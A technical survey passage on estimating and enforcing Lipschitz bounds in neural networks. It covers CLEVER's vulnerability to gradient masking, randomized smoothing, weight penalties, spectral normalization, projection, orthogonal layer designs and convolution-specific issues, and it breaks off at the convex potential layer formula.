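Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows how to make the CLEVER score fail. A staircase function rounds each pixel value up to one of 255 levels before the image enters the network. The change is invisible, and the classifier remains about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

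A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. Each ramp is like the steep stretch in the one-dimensional example, and there are 255 of them for each pixel. The function is now Lipschitz, with a very large constant, but a random point almost never lands on a ramp. For 3,072 pixel values and 512,000 samples, ramps that take up $10^{-12}$ of each step would leave a 99.8% chance that every gradient is zero.

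The staircase is an example of gradient masking, which is any property of a network that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making it more robust. Masking can also arise by accident, for example when a sigmoid unit's input is so large that the computer rounds its slope to zero. Goodfellow's main practical concern is that nothing warns the user when this happens. A high CLEVER score may mean that the network is robust or only that its gradients have vanished. He writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees that CLEVER has a soundness problem, meaning that its results are not guaranteed to be true.

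Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know whether it contains a staircase. The designers can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which computes the gradient as if the staircase were the identity function. The program still sends each sampled image $x$ through the staircase $h$, but it records the classifier's gradient at $h(x)$ instead of the zero gradient of the staircase and classifier combined. Weng and colleagues also compute gradients of the raw scores to avoid the flat parts of the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities.

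They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network, adding either a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour or JPEG compression. Neither of these two kinds of masking inflated the scores. When the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression.

The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about and can remove, but not with ramps hidden in the trained weights or accidental rounding in the middle of a network. The substitute gradient also belongs to a different function. If $h$ turned every image into the same grey square, the output would be constant and $L$ would be 0, yet the substitute gradients could be large. An attack can use substitute gradients safely because it uses them only to choose which points to test and then computes the ratio from the real network, whereas CLEVER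 computes its estimate from the size of the gradients.

The same paper introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. It starts from the exact gradient norm $b$ at the image and accounts for how fast the gradient can change nearby. If $A$ is the largest spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball, the gap $g$ stays positive up to a distance of

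$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2A\,g(x_0)}}{A},$$

or up to $R$ if that is smaller. This would be a valid certificate if $A$ were an upper bound, but Weng and colleagues estimate $A$ by sampling and an extreme-value fit, so the problem returns one derivative higher. For a seven-layer tanh network and the runner-up class, the average score was 0.026, against 0.024 for the original method and an attack distance of 0.101.

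### What samples can guarantee

Random samples do give a rigorous bound on how common steep points are. Draw $N$ inputs independently from some distribution and let $m$ be the largest gradient norm among them. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution had a gradient norm above $m$, all $N$ samples would have missed the steepest share $\varepsilon$, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $N=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.003$ this probability is about 0.05, so we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of inputs from the distribution have a gradient norm above $m$.

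In the example with the steep stretch, if a thousand samples all have slope 1, we would conclude that at most 0.3% of the interval is steeper than 1. This is true, since the real share is 0.1%, but it doesn't limit how steep that 0.1% is. The conclusion is useful against random noise, which rarely hits the stretch, but not against an attacker, who can choose an input there.

An upper bound on $L$ requires an assumption about how the gradient behaves between samples. Suppose the gradient norm changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and every input lies within $h$ of a sampled point. Then $L\le m+Kh$, where $m$ is the largest gradient norm at the sampled points. On the interval $[0,1]$, a thousand evenly spaced points give $h=0.0005$, but for a 784-pixel image, a grid with only two values per pixel has $2^{784}$ points. ReLU networks don't satisfy the assumption because their gradients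 jump. For smooth networks, using this bound requires first proving an upper bound on $K$.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and predicts the class that gets the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most about $0.4\,r/\sigma$. The noise ensures this bound for any original network, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Sampling is needed only to estimate the winning class's share of the vote at one input, as in an ordinary poll. If that share is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence and $\sigma=0.5$, then with the same confidence, moving the input by up to 0.5 can't change the prediction, because the share would have to fall by 0.4 before another class could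 win. The drawbacks are that each prediction takes many runs of the network and that the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

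## Training with penalties, rescaling and projection

Training can look for weights that fit the data and also keep the Lipschitz constant small. Kuang and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat L(\theta)\le L^* .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and $L^*$ for the largest constant allowed. The network's true constant $L$ takes too long to compute, so training uses a computable substitute $\hat L$. If $\hat L$ is an upper bound, every network that satisfies the constraint $\hat L\le L^*$ also has $L\le L^*$. If that bound is loose, the constraint also excludes networks whose true constant is small enough, and the loss ends up higher than necessary. If $\hat L$ is a lower bound, such as the largest gradient in a sample, satisfying the constraint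 doesn't guarantee that $L\le L^*$.

The product bound, the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$, can be extremely loose for an ordinary network, but training that lowers it can also make it tighter. For example, the linear layers $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$ together compute the identity, so $L=1$, but their product bound is 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that among all ways of writing the identity as a product of square matrices, the lowest product bound is 1, and that it occurs when every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. They have no such theorem for networks with activation functions, where the evidence is experimental.

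### Penalties on the weights

The smallest change to a training step adds a term to the loss. The spectral-norm penalty, which Luo and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Yoshida and Miyato, is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\|W_k\|_2^2$. Its gradient acts only along the direction that each matrix stretches most, so a step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the largest singular value by $1-\alpha\lambda$ and leaves the others unchanged. With $\alpha\lambda=0.01$, singular values of 3, 2 and 0.5 become 2.97, 2 and 0.5. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would shrink all three by 1%.

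Power iteration finds the direction in which a weight matrix stretches its input most. A small error does little harm because the estimate only guides training. The main drawback is that $\lambda$ penalizes steepness without limiting it, so the resulting bound can't be known in advance. After training, the product of the weight matrices' norms, if computed accurately, is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, as it is for any network.

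The Parseval penalty, from a 2017 paper by Cisse and others, pulls all the singular values towards 1:

$$R(W)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2 ,$$

where $F$ marks the Frobenius norm. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with $\beta$ and the step size both equal to ½, is one round of a classical algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix, the Björck–Bowie iteration. It changes each singular value separately:

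$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma\left(1+\tfrac12(1-\sigma^2)\right).$$

Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Near 1, each round roughly squares the remaining error. A large starting value can make the iteration diverge (3 becomes −9), so users first rescale the matrix to a norm of at most 1.

The penalty guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1 only if it reaches zero, although Luo and colleagues write that it ensures this bound. During training, the loss moves the weights away from zero penalty, and Brau and colleagues note that only a few rounds per update are practical, so the matrices are only close to orthogonal. Small excesses compound with depth. If each of 50 layers has a norm of 1.02, the product bound is 2.7. The remaining error still gives a valid bound for each layer, since $\|W\|_2\le\sqrt{1+\|W^\top W-I\|_F}$.

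### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm instead of adding a penalty. The program stores $W$, but the layer computes with $W/\|W\|_2$, which has norm 1. Backpropagation differentiates through the division, so the optimizer can update $W$ without a constraint.

Miyato and others proposed the method in 2018 for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. An approximate norm is good enough for that purpose. Implementations usually run one round of power iteration per update, starting from the previous update's vector, because the weights change little between updates. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the rescaled layer's norm is at least 1 and usually slightly above it. A robustness certificate therefore needs a more accurate calculation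 of the norm from the final weights.

Normalization also scales small matrices up. It multiplies a layer with norm 0.2 by 5, even if a flatter function would fit the data better. It preserves the ratios between singular values, so a layer with norm 1 may still shrink most directions.

### Projection after each update

Projection allows an ordinary gradient step and then corrects the result. In the method of Gouk and others, also from 2018, each layer has a limit $c$, and the correction is

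$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|/c)} .$$

The method shrinks any weight matrix whose norm exceeds the limit $c$ until its norm equals $c$, and leaves other matrices unchanged. With $K$ layers and activations with Lipschitz constant 1, setting $c=(L^*)^{1/K}$ keeps the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant at or below $L^*$ after every update. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) lists Gouk's version as using the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. Both are computed from sums of absolute values along columns or rows, so they need no iteration and have no convergence error.

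In the Euclidean norm, this correction shrinks more than it has to. With a limit of 1, it turns singular values of 2 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.25. The nearest matrix within the limit has singular values of 1 and 0.5, but finding it requires a full singular value decomposition.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) uses projection on a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, which replaces the controller of a simulated chemical reactor. The original controller solves an optimization problem at every time step, and the network is about 35 times faster. The limit on the Lipschitz constant was 3.5, and the trained network's product bound, including the constants of its GELU activations, was 3.4999.

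The limit was meant to guarantee that the network's output stays within 0.05 of the original controller's. Both functions change slowly, so if they agree at closely spaced training points, they nearly agree in between. With Lipschitz constants of 3.15 for the controller and 3.5 for the network, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point, which took 6.4 million points. A limit of 35 would have required about a thousand times as many, because the state has four dimensions.

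The bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is rigorous, but the value of 3.15 for the original controller is only an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues computed it from finite differences at 10,000 points, which gives a lower bound, although the argument requires an upper bound. The largest error in 16,000 test evaluations was 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05, but these tests cannot replace the missing upper bound.

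Weight clipping, an older and cruder projection, limits each weight separately to a range such as −0.01 to 0.01. It takes almost no computation, and with this range it bounds the norm of an $m\times n$ weight matrix by $0.01\sqrt{mn}$. This bound grows with the size of the layer, from 1 for a 100 × 100 matrix to 10 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Luo and colleagues cite later criticism that clipping reduces what the network can represent and can make gradients explode or vanish.

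### Convolutions and batch normalization

Rescaling and projection guarantee the intended Lipschitz bound only if they use the norm of the linear map the layer applies. For a convolution, reshaping the filter's weights into a matrix and taking that matrix's norm can give a value that is too small, and these errors multiply across layers.

A 3 × 3 filter with one channel and nine weights of 1/3 reshapes into a single row with norm 1, so spectral normalization does not change it. But on a uniformly grey image, every output pixel away from the edge is three times the input. This can happen because each pixel away from the edge appears in nine overlapping patches, so the patches together can have up to nine times the squared length of the image. Ten such layers could magnify a change by almost $3^{10}=59{,}049$ on a large image, even though the computed bound is 1. Dividing the normalized weights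 by a further factor of 3 restores a valid bound, but gives many layers smaller Lipschitz constants than necessary.

Delattre and colleagues trace the shortcut to the paper that introduced spectral normalization, but Brau and colleagues say that method uses the norm of the convolution itself. Anyone who needs a certificate should check which norm the software computes.

Batch normalization causes a similar error. This layer, common in image networks, divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of images and multiplies it by a learned scale. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the learned scale is 1, the layer magnifies changes in that channel tenfold. During training it can cancel spectral normalization, because dividing the preceding weights by a constant also divides the standard deviation by that constant. Finlay and colleagues compared four papers that control products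 of weight norms and found that only Gouk's accounted for batch normalization.

### Penalties on sampled gradients and pairs

Another group of methods penalizes steepness at particular inputs. The best known comes from Wasserstein GANs, where a network called the critic gives scores to real and generated images. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is the largest difference in average score that a 1-Lipschitz critic can achieve, so the critic has to be 1-Lipschitz for its scores to measure that distance. The first version used weight clipping. Gulrajani and others replaced it in 2017 with the gradient penalty

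$$\mathbb{E}_x\big(\|\nabla D(x)\|_2-1\big)^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the critic and $x$ a sampled image. In practice the samples are random points on lines between real and generated images. Training needs the derivative of a gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass.

If the average penalty is $\eta$, at most a share $\eta/(s-1)^2$ of the sampled distribution has a gradient norm of $s$ or more. For $\eta=0.01$, at most one point in 10,000 has a norm of 11 or more. This bound makes steep points rare without limiting their steepness. A region with gradient norm 100 that contains a share $10^{-10}$ of the distribution adds only about $10^{-6}$ to the penalty, so training with the penalty does almost nothing to remove it.

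For each sampled input $x$, adversarial Lipschitz regularization uses a few gradient steps to search for a nearby $y$ with a large ratio $\rho(x,y)$, then adds a penalty to the training loss if the ratio exceeds the target. The ratio involves only the network's outputs, so the penalty doesn't require differentiating a gradient. "Cheap Lipschitz training" avoids most of the search by keeping pairs with large ratios from one batch to the next. The weights change little in one update, so an old pair is usually a good starting point and needs only one or two steps of gradient ascent.

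These methods lower the largest ratio that the search has found. That ratio is only a lower bound on $L$, so lowering it doesn't give an upper bound. Flattening the network between one pair of points may leave it just as steep between another pair, or make it steeper there.

In an early experiment of this kind, Finlay and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and already computes the gradient of the loss for each image. They penalized the largest gradient norm in each batch, which they call an underestimate of the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The table gives their results for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. The gradient norm in the table is the largest change in any single score per unit of Euclidean distance.

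| Training | Largest gradient norm on test images | Error under attacks of size 0.1 | Median distance of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.70 | 54.0% | 0.09 |
| Adversarial | 5.22 | 13.5% | 0.30 |
| Adversarial, with gradient penalty and tanh layer | 1.32 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The largest observed gradient fell by a factor of ten, but product bounds for the networks in the study ranged from $10^{12}$ to $10^{23}$, so the proved limits remained useless. The last row also combines the penalty with a tanh layer, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The tanh layer compresses the scores, which can shrink their gradients without changing which class scores highest. Where it saturates, it can also hinder a gradient-based attack.

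Penalizing the gradient of the loss also only partly controls the gradient of the scores. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the scores multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If the network assigns 99.9% to the correct class, that difference has a length of at most 0.0014, so the loss can have a small gradient even where the scores have a large one.

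### Semidefinite conditions during training

LipSDP gives tighter upper bounds than the product of norms, so it is a natural candidate for $\hat L$. It is hard to use in training because its matrix contains products of the weights and the multipliers. The problem is convex when the network is fixed and only the multipliers are unknown, but it becomes nonconvex in training, when the weights are unknown too.

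*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* describes Lip-Loop, a method that introduces new variables in which the Lipschitz condition becomes convex. Training alternates between gradient steps on the weights and a semidefinite program for the certificate, with a growing penalty on any disagreement between the weights and the new variables. On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, while ordinary training gave a bound of 140.6 with 96.5% accuracy. The time to solve each semidefinite program grows with the cube of the number of units. Training may not converge, and the certificate applies to the actual weights only once they agree with the new variables.

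The same paper offers a faster version for large networks, which bounds each layer separately. Multiplying these bounds gives the ordinary product bound, so this version is not equivalent to solving LipSDP, although the paper presents it that way. For $|x|$, the product bound is 2, while LipSDP gives 1. To save more time, the method checks each layer only along a small number $m$ of random directions and penalizes any amount by which the layer exceeds its bound along them.

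The paper claims that the resulting bound holds with high probability once training converges. That argument works for a matrix chosen independently of the random directions, but here training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty along a fixed set of directions. A steep direction orthogonal to all $m$ of them adds nothing to the penalty, so a reliable certificate would need the full norms of the final weights.

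On CIFAR-10, the low-memory method used 0.24 GB of memory, while a semidefinite method used 60 GB. Their reported bounds were similar (13.6 and 14.8, respectively). On ImageNet, the low-memory method's reported bound for an 18-layer network was 65,464. Even if that number is valid, an image with a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of only 0.0001.

### Sine–cosine units and an adjustable penalty

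Kuang and colleagues keep the product bound but change the network to make the bound tighter. Their activation function replaces each number $v$ with two, $\cos v$ and $\sin v$. The derivatives are $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, and since $\sin^2v+\cos^2v=1$, a small change in $v$ moves the pair by the same distance. Unlike ReLU units, these units can't go dead. Points far apart may still end up close together, because sine and cosine repeat.

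The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

$$w\sin(x+b)=(w\sin b)\cos x+(w\cos b)\sin x .$$

This matters because the product bound ignores biases. The function $\sin x+\sin(x+\pi)$ is always 0, but its product bound is 2 when it is written as a network with two sine units and biases. When it is written as a combination of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, both output weights are 0, so the bound is also 0.

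A trainable scale $s$ for each unit turns the pair $\cos(v)$ and $\sin(v)$ into $s\cos(v/s)$ and $s\sin(v/s)$. Changing $s$ alters how fast the functions oscillate but not their largest slope, so the network gains flexibility without raising its Lipschitz bound.

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}+\mu\hat L$, where $\hat L$ is the product bound and $\mu$ is adjusted automatically. Every 200 steps the program applies

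$$\mu\leftarrow\mu\,\frac{\hat L}{L^*} .$$

The penalty weight doubles when the bound is twice the target and halves when the bound is half the target. This rule, called the exponential method of multipliers, moves the bound towards the target, whereas an ordinary penalty needs trial and error to reach a chosen bound. The network can still exceed the limit between adjustments. The program computes the norms by eigenvalue decomposition at every step, which is practical for layers of width 100.

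Kuang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with ten targets from 10 to 100. They compared it with Sandwich layers, Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL), Convex Potential Layers (CPL) and SDP-based Lipschitz Layers (SLL), four designs that satisfy the bound for any values of their trainable parameters. They also trained a ReLU network with the same adjustable penalty. The table shows the training loss at five of the targets.

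| Target $L^*$ | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU, adjustable penalty | Sine–cosine, adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | **3.1 × 10⁻⁴** | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | **3.2 × 10⁻⁵** | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | **9.0 × 10⁻⁶** |
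| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | **2.1 × 10⁻⁷** |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | **8.4 × 10⁻⁹** |

The sine–cosine network had the lowest loss at the seven loosest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. Sandwich and SLL also beat the sine–cosine network at targets of 10 and 12.9. The sine–cosine units helped most in the middle of the range. The ReLU network's loss was six times that of the sine–cosine network at a target of 10, twelve times at 27.8 and less than twice at 100. At the three loosest targets, even the ReLU network with the plain product bound had a lower loss than all four special designs.

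These differences in loss are a poor measure of robustness. When the loss is very small, it is roughly proportional to $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the margin. At a target of 100, the sine–cosine network's loss is 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's, which corresponds to about 0.9 more margin but only 0.006 more certified radius. At a target of 10, CPL's lead by a factor of 1.8 corresponds to about 0.04 more certified radius. The new method therefore did worse at the target where the gap in loss made more difference to the certified radius. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, and Kuang and colleagues report no certified robust accuracy.

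The losses for the adjustable penalty are averages over the steps at which the network met its target. One sine–cosine network ended training above its target, with a bound of 77.60 against a target of 77.43. This is harmless if the certificate uses the final bound instead of the target.

The second test used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. With a Lipschitz bound of 1 and images compressed to between 8 and 128 numbers, the sine–cosine network's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other constrained networks improved on principal component analysis by more than about 1%. But the bound of 1 holds in a norm that each network learned during training. Converting to the Euclidean norm could multiply the bound by a large factor, which the training didn't limit.

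The autoencoders also provide the best evidence that training tightens the product bound. In the sine–cosine networks, whose upper bounds were between 0.97 and 0.99, a search for input pairs with a high ratio of output distance to input distance found ratios of 0.52 to 0.76. The bounds were therefore at most 1.9 times the true Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks with the same adjustable penalty, they were at most 4 times the true constant, compared with 100 or more times in earlier experiments on networks trained without such a penalty.

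| Method | Extra cost per training step | Guarantee afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm penalty | Power iteration for each layer | No preset limit; the product of the final norms is valid |
| Parseval penalty | A few matrix products for each layer | Norms near 1; the remaining error bounds the excess |
| Spectral normalization | Usually one round of power iteration for each layer | Norm of 1 only if the computed norm is accurate and belongs to the actual layer |
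| Projection | One norm for each layer | Product bound at or below the target, on the same condition |
| Weight clipping | Almost none | Valid but loose bound that grows with layer size |
| Gradient penalty | A second backward pass | None on $L$; limits how common steep points are |
| Adversarial or cheap Lipschitz training | Gradient steps on pairs of inputs | None on $L$; lowers the largest ratio found |
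| Lip-Loop | Repeated semidefinite programs, cubic in the number of units | Valid bound once weights and certificate agree |
| Penalty along random directions | Small eigenvalue problem for each layer | None until someone computes the full norms |
| Adjustable penalty on the product bound | Exact norms for each layer | The final product bound is valid and close to the target |

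## Layers and optimisers that keep the bound exactly

The methods in this section build the limit on the Lipschitz constant into the layer, whereas a penalty on the weights gives no preset limit and projection has to correct the weights after every update. The optimizer adjusts a matrix $\theta$ freely, and the layer computes $\Phi(\theta)x+b$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed map that returns a matrix with spectral norm at most 1. Ordinary gradient descent works unchanged, as it does with spectral normalization. After training, the program can compute $\Phi(\theta)$ once and store it, so a dense layer runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

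A network built from such layers can have any Lipschitz bound $\gamma$, not only 1. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) set the bound by multiplying both the input and the output by $\sqrt\gamma$. They train controllers for simulated machines and use the known bound to limit the network's second and third derivatives, which speeds up the proof that the controlled machine is stable.

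### Why orthogonal matrices give a tighter bound

A spectral norm of 1 in every layer doesn't make the product bound tight. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,1)$ both have norm 1, but their product halves every vector. The bound is 1 and the true constant is 0.5, so every radius certified with the bound is half what the true constant would give.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they don't shrink vectors in any direction. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so its norm is exactly 1, the same as the product bound. Orthogonal layers also preserve the gradient's length during backpropagation. If 20 layers each halved the gradient in some direction, that component would be about a million times smaller when it reached the first layer. ReLU still discards part of the signal, so these networks usually replace it with MaxMin, which sorts activations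 in pairs and preserves the length of the activation vector.

### Five maps from free parameters to a bounded matrix

**AOL.** Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of $\theta$:

$$W=\theta D^{-1/2},\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\big| .$$

Here $D$ is diagonal, and $(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}$ is the inner product of columns $i$ and $j$. A column therefore shrinks more if it is long or overlaps with other columns. To see why this is enough, use $2|y_iy_j|\le y_i^2+y_j^2$ for any vector $y$:

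$$\|\theta y\|^2=\sum_{i,j}(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\,y_iy_j\le\sum_i D_{ii}\,y_i^2 .$$

Setting $y=D^{-1/2}x$ turns this into $\|Wx\|^2\le\|x\|^2$.

If the columns of a square $\theta$ are perpendicular, the rescaling gives each of them length 1 and $W$ is orthogonal. If they are not perpendicular, $W$ shrinks some directions. For the columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the singular values of $W$ are 1 and 0.41. Prach and Lampert report that training brings the matrices close to orthogonal, but the guarantee does not depend on this.

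**Cayley transform.** This map, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021, starts from the matrix $A=\theta-\theta^\top$. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$, and so $x^\top Ax=0$ for every $x$. The layer uses

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists because $x^\top(I+A)x=\|x\|^2$, which is positive unless $x=0$. Any input can therefore be written as $y=(I+A)x$, which gives $Wy=(I-A)x$. The cross terms in $\|y\|^2$ and $\|Wy\|^2$ are zero, so both squared lengths equal $\|x\|^2+\|Ax\|^2$ and $W$ preserves length.

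In two dimensions we can follow the whole calculation:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}\cdot\frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The result is a rotation by 90°. Replacing the 1 in $A$ with a number $a$ gives a rotation by $2\arctan a$. A rotation by 180° would need an infinite $a$, so the transform can only approach it.

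**Exponential.** Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), from a 2021 paper by Singla and Feizi, uses

$$W=\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\dots$$

The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $W$ is orthogonal. For the matrix $A$ above, $W$ is a rotation by one radian, about 57°.

A computer has to stop the series somewhere, and the truncated sum isn't exactly orthogonal. Stopping after $\tfrac12A^2$ in this example gives a matrix with norm 1.118, and ten such layers could magnify a change threefold. SOC reduces the error by first limiting the norm of $A$. Even so, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that SOC layers may have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

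**Polar factor.** Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), from 2022, computes

$$W=\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

If $\theta=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then $W=UV^\top$. The map sets every singular value to 1 and keeps the singular vectors unchanged, which gives the orthogonal matrix closest to $\theta$.

LOT finds the inverse square root with Newton's method. In exact arithmetic, each round changes the singular values of $W$ by the same rule as the Björck–Bowie iteration. A small singular value grows by a factor of only 1.5 per round, so one that starts at 0.001 reaches about 0.06 after ten rounds.

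Lai and colleagues initialised LOT with ordinary random weights instead of the recommended identity matrix. Even after 50 rounds, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value remained well above 1, which they regard as a possible violation of the Lipschitz bound. The ratio shows that the layer was not orthogonal, but its largest singular value could still have been at most 1, so the experiment doesn't show that a certificate would be false.

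A related method needs less computation than LOT. It computes the Cholesky decomposition $\theta^\top\theta=LL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular, and uses $W=\theta L^{-\top}$. This $W$ is orthogonal because $W^\top W=L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top}=I$.

**Block reflector.** The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer by Lai and colleagues needs no iteration. Its free parameters form a tall matrix $V$ with $m$ rows and $n<m$ independent columns, and

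$$W=I-2P,\qquad P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the subspace spanned by the columns of $V$. $W$ negates vectors in that subspace and leaves vectors perpendicular to it unchanged, so it is a reflection and preserves length. The identity $P^2=P$ gives $W^2=I-4P+4P=I$. For $V=(1,1)^\top$, the layer swaps the two coordinates and reverses their signs.

If $V$ were square and invertible, $P$ would be the identity and $W$ would always equal $-I$, so the layer would have nothing to learn. With fewer columns, a BRO matrix is still symmetric, so one layer can't produce a 90° rotation, although two reflections in a row can. Lai and colleagues tried values of $n$ from $m/8$ to $3m/4$ in one network. Accuracy varied by little more than a percentage point, while the time per training epoch rose from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes.

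A layer that changes the number of dimensions can't have a square weight matrix, so Lai and colleagues build a square orthogonal matrix of the larger size and delete rows or columns. Deleting columns leaves a matrix that preserves the length of every vector, while deleting rows leaves one that can shorten vectors but not lengthen them.

### Convolutions

Making each slice of a convolution's kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring patches of the image overlap. There are two ways to make the whole convolution orthogonal.

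One way is to construct a small kernel that already satisfies the bound. AOL does this by summing the absolute inner products over all spatial offsets and channels. Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), from 2019, composes a kernel from simple steps. Each step splits the channel vector at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and shifts the other by one pixel. Neither splitting nor shifting changes the total length, so the composed kernel preserves it too. After training, one can store an AOL or BCOP kernel and run it as a standard convolution.

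SOC also uses small kernels, but the exponential of such a kernel would cover the whole image. The layer therefore applies the exponential series directly to the input, with another convolution for each term. Brau and colleagues point out that this leaves no finished kernel to store, so inference stays slow.

Cayley, LOT and BRO layers split a circular convolution into one matrix per spatial frequency, as Gram iteration does, and apply a map for dense matrices to each one.

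Transforming the result back would give a kernel as large as the image, so the layer multiplies in frequency space instead. This takes one Fourier transform and one inverse transform per layer, even at inference. The weights also take far more memory. For a 32 × 32 feature map with 512 channels, there are 1,024 matrices with 268 million complex entries in total, while a 3 × 3 kernel has 2.4 million real weights. A symmetry of the Fourier transform makes half of the matrices redundant.

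Circular padding mixes opposite edges of the image. Lai and colleagues reduce this effect by adding a border of zeros before the transform and cropping it afterwards. Cropping slightly reduces the output's norm, so the layer is no longer exactly orthogonal, but its Lipschitz constant is still at most 1.

The table gives their estimates of the number of multiplications, up to constant factors, for a $k\times k$ kernel applied to a batch of $b$ images of size $s\times s$ with $c$ channels. Here $t$ is the number of rounds or terms, and $\kappa$ is the share $n/m$ in BRO.

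| Layer | Processing the images | Transforming the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | $bs^2c^2k^2$ | None |
| SOC | $t\,bs^2c^2k^2$ | $t\,c^2k^2$ |
| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $s^2c^3$ |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $4t\,s^2c^3$ |
| BRO | $bs^2c^2$ | $\kappa\,s^2c^3$ |

For Cayley layers with 512 channels and batches of 256 images, transforming the weights takes about twice as many multiplications as processing the images. The program has to repeat the weight transformation at every training step, but not at inference.

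### Layers that include the activation

The next three designs constrain a linear map and its activation together. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), computes

$$f(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top\sigma(\theta x+b),$$

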